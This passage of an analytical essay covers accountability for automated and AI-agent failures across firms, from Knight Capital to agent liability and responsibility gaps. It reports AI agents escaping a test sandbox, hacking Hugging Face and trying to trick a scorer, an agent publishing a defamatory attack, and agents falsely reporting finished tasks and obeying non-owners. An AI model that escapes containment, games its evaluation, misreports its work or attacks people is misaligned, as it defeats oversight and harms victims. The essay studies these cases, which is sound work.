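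That caution seems right. By the CFTC's own account, Sarao switched off the layering software at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. He had also spoofed for years on days when no crash followed. His orders probably made a fragile market worse, but they don't explain the loop between the fund and the trading firms. He could be punished because he had broken a rule, and his punishment covered years of fraud, so we can infer little from it about his share of the blame for the crash.

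### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how faulty software caused a failure at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The case is a useful contrast to failures that arise when rival organisations' systems act on each other, because the fault lay within a single firm.

Knight had to update the eight servers running the software that sends orders to exchanges. A technician missed one, and no second person checked. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While in use, Power Peg divided a large order into small ones and stopped once the exchanges had filled the total. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted filled shares and didn't test Power Peg again. The update reused a software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

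When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and reactivated the old code. Because the code had no working count, it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

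Knight's staff had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the opening. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up, but the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the cause, its technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

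The SEC found several controls missing:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it.
- The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but going over the limit didn't stop any orders.
- The main monitoring screen sent no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them by heart.
- Knight had no written procedure for installing new code on this system.

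The unused $2 million limit is the most striking. If the two positions, $6.65 billion together, had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A limit that blocked orders automatically could therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss, with no human reaction at all. (Knight might have needed a higher limit for normal business, but even $200 million would have stopped the orders within about a minute and a half.)

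Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first penalty under its market access rule. Accountability was much simpler than after the Flash Crash because Knight had written, installed and run the software and had lost the money, and a rule already required it to control this kind of risk.

Most of Knight's trades stood because of rules the exchanges had adopted after the Flash Crash. For an event involving more than 20 stocks, the exchanges would normally cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price. Trades in only six stocks qualified. According to the SEC's order, Knight dominated trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, but few moved close to 30 per cent.

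Knight would have preferred to cancel the remaining trades, but its counterparties had usually done nothing wrong, and many would already have resold what they bought. Letting the trades stand put the loss on the only firm that could have prevented it. It also gives other brokers a strong reason to test their software.

### Safeguards that work before anyone can react

Regulators and exchanges introduced or strengthened five main safeguards after these events. Only the first three can limit harm while it is happening.

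| Safeguard | What it does before a person can react | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands and halts | Blocks trades too far from recent prices, or pauses the market | Deciding during the pause what a fair price is |
| Broker checks | Blocks orders that look mistaken or exceed a firm's limits | Setting sensible limits and covering every system |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, if a preset limit triggers it | Pressing it, if nothing automatic does |
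| Shared audit trail | Nothing | Working out afterwards who did what |
| Fixed criteria for cancelling trades | Nothing, but traders know beforehand which trades will stand | Applying the criteria and settling the losses |

US exchanges began using price bands for individual shares in 2013. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5 per cent away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading that share for five minutes. Pausing them all together fixes a weakness from 2010, when one market paused and the others kept trading. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 also halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes.

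CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later version of the five-second pause. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, while the exchange's software delays matching them. In the EU, CME Group's *BrokerTec EU MTF Operational Parameters Annex* sets out price bands that automatically reject orders at extreme prices.

Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the US bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to price the funds because some of the shares they held had stopped trading.

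The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange. Knight was already subject to this rule when it failed. The rule relies on firms to anticipate their own failures, so it will miss some. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. A chief executive must also certify the controls every year, and Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate without noticing.

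US exchanges offered firms kill switches after Knight's failure, and since 2018 EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. If a person has to press the switch, its value depends on how quickly that person understands the problem. Knight's staff spent most of an hour looking for the cause when they could have disconnected first.

The joint report on the Flash Crash took almost five months, partly because investigators had to assemble records from many firms and exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks every order in US shares and options from start to finish. Firms have until the next morning to report to it, so it can't be used to stop a crash. It also doesn't cover futures, where the Flash Crash began, so an investigator of a similar crash today would still have to combine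 records from markets overseen by two regulators.

The Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure involved fairly simple programs whose rules a person could read. Even so, the CFTC warned in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) that markets had to reconsider controls which "relied on human judgment and speeds". Software that learns its own strategy makes oversight harder still, because people may not be able to read the rules it follows.

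### Regulators' warnings about AI traders

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee worried that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make turmoil more likely, though nobody had told it to.

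FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. These are warnings about what could happen, not descriptions of a crash that AI traders have caused.

The worry about interaction has some experimental support. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let learning programs trade against each other in simulated markets. Without any agreement or messages, the programs learned to avoid competing hard and earned higher profits than competition would have allowed. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so the result shows only that this can happen.

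Price bands work regardless of why a program is selling, so they should still limit a sudden crash. Manipulation law may be harder to apply. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, which Sarao had. If a model discovers the same trick by trial and error, its owner may not have had that intent, and prosecutors would need another ground, such as failure to supervise the model.

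### Whether opposing military systems could start a fight by themselves

All the market safeguards rely on a body with authority over every participant, and opposing armed forces have no such body. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, used the Flash Crash to warn of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018).

Imagine that two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One navy's software treats a targeting radar as preparation for an attack and jams it. The other's treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. A radar fault on one boat could then lead to a sinking within seconds, and nearby boats might join in. Both navies would have software that did exactly what its commanders wanted. The argument that such a clash could outrun national leaders depends on four premises:

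1. Both sides let software use force without waiting for approval, because waiting would put them at a disadvantage.
2. Each side's software treats the other's response as a new provocation.
3. Several rounds pass before leaders understand what is happening.
4. No outside body can pause both sides.

The first premise is plausible for missile defence, where some ships' guns can already fire automatically because a sailor would be too slow. It is much less plausible for large attacks, because leaders have strong reasons to keep those decisions for themselves, including fear of mistakes and of their own officers acting without permission. A fight between a few boats need not escalate to weapons that only a president can release.

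The second premise depends on settings that each side chooses. A navy can program its boats to retreat when another boat jams them, or to fire only once before asking for orders. The booksellers on Amazon could see each other's prices, but a navy has a reason to keep its settings secret, since an enemy could exploit them. The two sides therefore can't test their systems together, and neither can predict how they will behave together.

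Distance and limited supplies weaken the third premise. Ships need hours to bring in reinforcements, aircraft have to refuel, and boats run out of ammunition, so leaders may have time to intervene after the first exchange. Cyberattacks are an exception, because software can spread and repeat an attack without moving anything physical.

Leaders may also find it easier to hold back when they have lost only a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, objecting that they could kill about 150 people. Calling them off would have been harder if Iran had killed an American crew.

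Evidence from games gives the argument limited support. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but this was a single game with invented future forces. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and because they acted in turns, as national leaders, the study bears more on the judgment of AI advisers than on speed.

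The argument that automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone can object is fairly convincing for local fights and cyberattacks. It is much weaker for nuclear war, because leaders would have to have handed over a decision they guard closely. The greater danger may lie between these cases, when a local clash that nobody ordered sinks a ship and leaders have an hour and little information to decide whether the other side meant it.

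### What the US and China have agreed

When one organisation's automated system acts on a rival's, an agreed way to ask whether the action was deliberate would help. The US and China agreed to set one up for AI when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching written statements from both governments. The two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications. The next exchange of views was due by November,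 which IANS linked to an expected meeting between Trump and Xi at a summit in Shenzhen.

The quoted commitments are to talk and to set up a channel. They don't define an incident, require either side to report one, set a time for replying, or mention human control. Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but that was his own statement.

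Such a channel is too slow to stop software that reacts in seconds, but it could keep leaders from misreading a clash afterwards, if somebody answers. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A duty to answer within an hour might therefore matter more than the equipment.

An earlier understanding does cover human control, but only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision, and both governments included this in their published summaries. It is a political statement with no means of verification, but each side can at least cite the other's summary.

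A broader promise to keep military AI under human control would be hard to apply, even if it were written down. If "human control" means an officer approves every shot, the promise rules out the automatic guns that ships already carry. If it means an officer sets limits beforehand, both navies in the disputed strait could keep the promise and still lose their boats.

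## When AI agents pass tasks between companies

The trading programs of 2010 interacted on exchanges, under rules that regulators supervised. AI agents can deal with each other without a shared venue, and some choose which other companies' agents to use. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, define an AI agent as software that perceives the world, can reason, and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. For example, an agent might book a flight that a chatbot would only recommend. It may hand part of that job to another company's agent, which may in turn rely on a third company.

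### An order for 160 chairs

In a hypothetical example, a language school asks its office assistant, an agent run by company X, to buy 40 chairs for at most €6,000 in total. X's agent divides 6,000 by 40 and asks company Y's purchasing agent for 40 chairs at up to €150 each. Y's agent finds a chair at €140 in company Z's catalogue and sends Z's ordering tool the quantity 40. But Z sells this chair in cartons of four, and its tool counts cartons, so the school receives 160 chairs and a bill for €22,400.

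| Party | What it authorised | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| The school | Spending up to €6,000 on 40 chairs | Its request and a message that the order went through |
| X | Its agent may choose outside purchasing agents and give them part of a task | The request, the instruction to Y and Y's reply |
| Y | Its agent may place orders that fit the instruction it received | X's instruction and the order to Z, but not the school's request |
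| Z | Its tool may accept orders from any account in good standing | An order for 40 cartons |

X's agent found Y in a directory while working on the request, so nobody at these companies chose the combination. If the directory lists 20 purchasing agents and each can order from 150 suppliers, X's staff would have 3,000 routes to test, and the directory may change every week. Agents have accountability horizons too. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the agent that coordinates a task sees little of how the others reason.

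X's instruction implied the same €6,000 total but no longer stated it, so Y's agent checked the price of a chair and nothing checked the bill. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent should never pass on more authority than it received. For spending, an agent with a limit of *L* that passes work to *n* others would have to give them limits that satisfy

*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ ≤ *L*

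The combined spending matters because two agents that each receive the full €6,000 could stay within their limits and still spend €12,000 between them. If the order had included the €6,000 as a hard cap on the total, Y's software could have blocked the payment.

### Experiments with agents that serve different parties

The chair order went wrong although every company acted in good faith. When agents serve parties with different interests, one agent may also exploit another. In *ConVerse* (2025), Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi had personal assistants arrange travel, housing and insurance with outside firms' agents, which slipped improper requests into plausible conversations. The researchers tried 864 such attacks on seven models. In the worst results, attempts to extract private information succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and attempts to breach security succeeded 60 per cent of the time.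 Real firms' agents presumably behave better than agents built to attack.

Agents can also choose their partners badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues had customers' agents buy from businesses' agents in a simulated market. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. If X's agent worked like this, it may have picked Y only because Y answered first.

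In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access and files, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to cause trouble. The paper describes eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and agents that reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. False reports are especially damaging in a chain of companies, because one company may see nothing of another's work except the reply. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases don't show how common failures are.

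### Srinivasan's argument about liability

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that chains like this break the assumptions behind three kinds of liability.

The first is component liability, which covers products made from several firms' parts. The maker of a part that isn't defective generally isn't liable when someone else builds it into a defective product. Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes someone chose the parts beforehand. X's agent combined its parts in seconds, and a court would have to decide whether X "assembled" something that nobody at X specified.

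Employer-style liability makes a firm answer for what its workers do on the job. Srinivasan argues that this liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when agents pass tasks between companies. This seems the weakest part of the argument. Employers often answer for acts they never authorised, and even for some they had forbidden, if the acts fall within the job. An agent who appoints a subagent is also responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Courts already deal with delegation between companies, though they could apply the subagent rule to software only by analogy.

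Joint fault allows a victim to sue several wrongdoers together. A court needs evidence of what each one contributed before it can divide the blame, and Srinivasan's argument is strong on this point. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the school can't show whether the error came from X's instruction, Y's order or Z's catalogue. California's AB 316 stops a company from defending itself by blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

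Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, is more optimistic about existing law and proposes that courts use an agent's log to find where it departed from its assigned task. In one real case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The departure is easy to find in this case because a single agent's log should contain it. For the chairs, a court would need logs from three companies. Yao and Srinivasan disagree about how much the law has to change, but their proposals require much the same evidence.

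### Whether the company that delegated should answer

A simpler solution is to make X pay the school. X let its agent hire outside help, so it should answer for the result, as a builder should after letting a foreman choose the subcontractors. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that an "autonomous" decision always traces back to permissions, training and deployments that people chose. Here, somebody at X decided to let the agent choose, even though nobody there chose Y or Z.

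The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes a similar view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent.

This reply is convincing as far as the school is concerned, because the school would have one firm to claim against and wouldn't need to know that Y or Z exists. X would also have a reason to restrict which agents its own agent may hire. Srinivasan suggests something similar as one possible reform: a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible.

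But if X bears the whole loss, Y and Z have little reason to take care, as in Holmström's model. X can give them a reason by recovering money from them, but that again requires evidence. It may also be unclear who launched the task, since the school delegated too, and X may have bought its agent from someone else. The reply works best for a firm's own customers, because a stranger harmed by an agent may not know which firm to approach.

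*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes deciding in advance who is liable. At agreed points in the chain, called liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either take on liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent has no money, so its company would have to accept that liability by contract. Y would have had to accept liability for Z's tool or send the order back to the school, where somebody might have noticed the 160 chairs. But if agents ask too often, people may approve without reading, as Cigna's doctors did.

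Desai and Riedl think that ordinary software engineering can prevent many of these errors, because an agent can do only what the other firm's interface allows. Z's tool could show the number of chairs and the total price, and require confirmation of unusually large orders. These checks would probably have prevented this mistake without a new law. However, Z earns money from large orders, so it has less reason than the school to add them.

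Srinivasan's argument is still mostly a forecast, because courts have had little chance to test these ideas on chains of agents. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger bad advice, but that case involved one company's software and its own customer. Lawyers cited in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) expected cases about chained agents from several vendors, but said in June that such cases had not fully arrived.

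### What a trace can prove

To recover its money, X has to show what happened at each handoff. Four technical measures would help.

With **verifiable identity**, each agent carries a digital credential that ties it to a company. Another firm can check that a message came from that company's registered agent, provided nobody has stolen the credential. The check doesn't show whether the agent behaved properly or who instructed it, and it can't identify an agent that has no credential. Adoption is at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, made agent identity a priority when it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In June, Srinivasan still described identity as the missing foundation for the other measures.

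**Signed delegation.** When X's agent passes on a task, it attaches a statement of what Y's agent may do, with a digital signature that exposes any later change. This would prove what authority X gave to Y, but not that the instruction was sensible. X's misleading "€150 each" would have carried a valid signature. One party's permission also doesn't replace another's. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a US court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts because Amazon hadn't authorised it, although the users had. Payments are the most developed use of signed delegation. In September 2025 Google announced a protocol, with more than 60 partner organisations, that records a customer's instructions to a shopping agent as signed "mandates".

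**With a log at each handoff**, each company records which agent acted, what it received and what it sent. In the chairs example, the logs would show "40 chairs" going from X to Y, "quantity 40" going from Y to Z, and 40 cartons in Z's system, which is enough to locate the misunderstanding. They wouldn't necessarily show why X's agent picked Y. A company could also alter its own log, although it would then no longer match the log on the other side of the handoff. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published a common format for recording agents' actions. Srinivasan wrote in June that exchanges between agents were typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, and that no law required companies to deploy the tools.

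**Common protocols** are shared formats for messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Using a protocol is not proof of anything by itself, but it makes different companies' logs much easier to combine. Common protocols are the most widely adopted of the four measures. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers using its protocol in December 2025, and more than 100 companies supported Google's by mid-2025. Agent2Agent lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings, which protects trade secrets but keeps an agent's reasons out of the shared record.

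All four measures depend on cooperation. Two incidents in 2026 show what happens when an operator hides, or doesn't know what its agents are doing.

### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, and the agent then published a long article attacking him personally. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machines. Shambaugh publicised what had happened, but in his summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Malicious AI*, he could describe the agent only as "of unknown ownership".

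The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication. The agent's written instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This deliberately created an accountability horizon, whereas most firms' horizons result from how their industry works.

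Some people doubted that the agent had acted alone, since outsiders couldn't see its instructions at first. Shambaugh believed the operator's claim that it had, but thought the question hardly mattered because personal attacks had become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The operator's responsibility doesn't depend much on whether the agent acted alone, because the operator let it post publicly, barely supervised it, and left it running for six days after the article appeared.

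The consequences were slight. The operator apologised, and the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub is no longer active. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which tries out a 20-question accountability test on OpenClaw, notes that the agent was the only identifiable actor. In Bovens's terms, the operator gave an account, but no forum could ask further questions or impose a penalty. Verifiable identity would help here only if GitHub refused agents that lacked it. GitHub would also need a way to tell agents from people, and many people contribute code under pseudonyms for good reasons.

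### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity problems, some of its agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked on 11–13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed the incident, reported that about 700 agents took part and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

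Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company didn't know which model had produced them. It suspected a leading AI laboratory, according to the Associated Press' *AI system hacks into another AI company on its own* (2026). This supports Srinivasan's claim that even a detailed log can't show who is responsible unless something connects the agent to its developer.

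OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal monitoring tool raised an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It promptly said so in public the next day, but Hugging Face's investigation had depended on the party that caused the harm to identify itself.

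Other companies' safeguards also hampered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

Responsibility is much clearer here than for the chairs. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and controlled the environment, so it couldn't plausibly blame a supplier or a customer. The legal basis for a penalty is less clear. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the main US computer-crime law requires intent, and no one at OpenAI intended the break-in. The commentary suggests that negligence fits better, because OpenAI chose to run models with offensive capabilities and some safeguards switched off in an environment that failed to contain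 them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and every record of the agents' actions. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. Delangue has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, which adds that Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models.

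OpenAI published its own account in August and commissioned the outside review. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July, though activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. The agents also breached a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) found that neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's July account named Modal.

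State governments have pressed OpenAI harder than the victim has. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware later served it with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators detailed information about the incidents. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order to stop the practices it calls unfair. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards,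 and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

No court has ruled on the allegations, but an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki gives some support to the complaint about withheld information. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, although employees said they had known for weeks.

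## Whether responsibility can disappear among many contributors

OpenAI couldn't plausibly blame anyone else for the attack on Hugging Face. But most errors in a chain of companies have several contributors, and people then tend to claim either that somebody is responsible but nobody can find out who, or that nobody is responsible at all. These claims are easy to confuse because the victim gets no redress in either case.

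Suppose a vendor's update makes a bank refuse every foreign payment for a night. Perhaps an engineer skipped a test and the vendor has since deleted the records. Or perhaps the vendor ran every reasonable test, the bank checked the update properly, and the failure came from a coincidence nobody could have foreseen. One way to tell such cases apart is to imagine a complete record of what everybody did and knew. If the record would show that somebody was at fault, the case is a problem of many hands. If it would show that nobody was, and yet someone ought to answer for the harm, there is a responsibility gap. Logs from three companies would show where the order for 160 chairs went wrong, so that was a problem of many hands.

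### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen.

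Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that more individuals can be held responsible than one might expect. Describing the outcome narrowly helps to identify them. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but a few identifiable people may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. It also helps to be less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. An executive can't foresee which employee will break which rule, but any competent executive knows that employees break rules and can take precautions.

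Investigators sometimes choose not to identify who was responsible for a failure. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and Thompson complains that it resorted to phrases such as "information was not shared". Readers who wanted to redesign the jobs that had failed could not tell from such phrases whose jobs they were.

Even after a thorough search, investigators may find that each contributor made only a small mistake, while the harm is far greater than those mistakes combined would seem to explain. In that case, there are identifiable people at fault, but none of them deserves blame in proportion to the disaster.

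In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies all four to machine learning. Software is made in firms where no one person makes all the decisions and different teams write different parts, and it depends on other firms' programs and on hardware. A fault can arise at any of these levels or between them. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a firm may build on a trained model that is itself the work of many hands.

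Bugs were another barrier, because developers could present errors as inevitable, a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, which is statistical. If a skin-cancer detector is right 94 per cent of the time, as tests suggested it would be, the developer can call any particular wrong diagnosis an expected error. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough for patients, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

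The two remaining barriers are blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Both help people avoid the consequences even when everyone can identify them as being at fault, so better tracing won't remove either barrier.

Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That seems right about the technology, but the firms that hold the records may not hand them over.

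### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that for some machines even perfect tracing would find nobody responsible. He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do and so give the operator control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

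A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, costing the executive's company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building had told it to do so.

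Robert Sparrow raised a similar worry about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills people in a way that would be a war crime for a soldier, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither made, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

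The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. The person must also have known the relevant facts, or been in a position to know them.
3. Some machines cause harm by acting in ways that nobody could control or predict.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible, although someone should answer for them.

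In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders who send out autonomous weapons have it, because whether a weapon does harm depends partly on them. Commanders can likewise be responsible for what follows from their orders to soldiers, even though they don't direct the soldiers' every movement.

This argument is convincing when one organisation decides whether to use the machine, sets its limits and can stop it, but it is weaker when control is divided. For example, a bank that can switch automatic refusals on and off, but can't test or change the model behind them, has rather little control. Still, the bank chose to switch on something it couldn't check, and it can answer for that choice.

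A firm may know that a kind of error will happen without being able to predict a particular instance. Matthias stresses that a machine which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, and he concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. By that reasoning, manufacturers are responsible for how they tested, limited and described a machine, even when they couldn't have foreseen what it did on a given day. His argument then covers only errors of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

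**Unpredictable machines.** Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning after their release, which many of today's models don't do. A deployed Claude, for example, stays the same until Anthropic trains a replacement. Such models are still hard to predict because people can't read how they reach their answers. Agents bring back some of Matthias's worry. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the file containing its own instructions while it is running.

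Few philosophers think that an AI system can be morally responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues say in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that this is because such a system can't choose not to act as it does. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that blame is only one part of holding something responsible, and that when blame is out of place, we can still demand answers from the people involved and correct the machine's behaviour. He is right, and this helps prevent further harm, but it does much less for people the machine has already harmed.

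It also isn't obvious that someone should answer for every unpredictable harm. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. An unforeseeable AI error could be a similar accident. The feeling that someone should answer is strongest when a company chose to take a risk for profit and strangers were harmed, but the company can usually answer for that choice.

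### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are four responsibility gaps rather than one, and that Matthias described only one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | An example under divided control |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The vendor, the bank and the developer all acted reasonably on what they knew |
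| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The bank's staff can't tell a customer why her payment scored 91 |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A public insurer can't explain a refusal that a private firm's software recommended |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able and willing to do it | Two firms each leave the monitoring to the other |

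A remedy for one gap can leave another open. If the vendor gave the bank a plain explanation with every score, the staff could answer the customer, but this wouldn't make anybody culpable. Punishing the vendor's chief executive might satisfy the public, but it wouldn't explain the scores.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that bureaucracies and large companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn. AI adds opacity and brings more organisations into each decision. Their example is a car whose driver relies on a carmaker's automated system, which uses one company's software, another's machine learning and data from other drivers. One agency sets the technical standards and another regulates the traffic. After a crash, each of these parties might have a legitimate excuse.

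That possibility matters beforehand too, because people who expect to have an excuse have less reason to be careful.

### Measuring one contributor's responsibility

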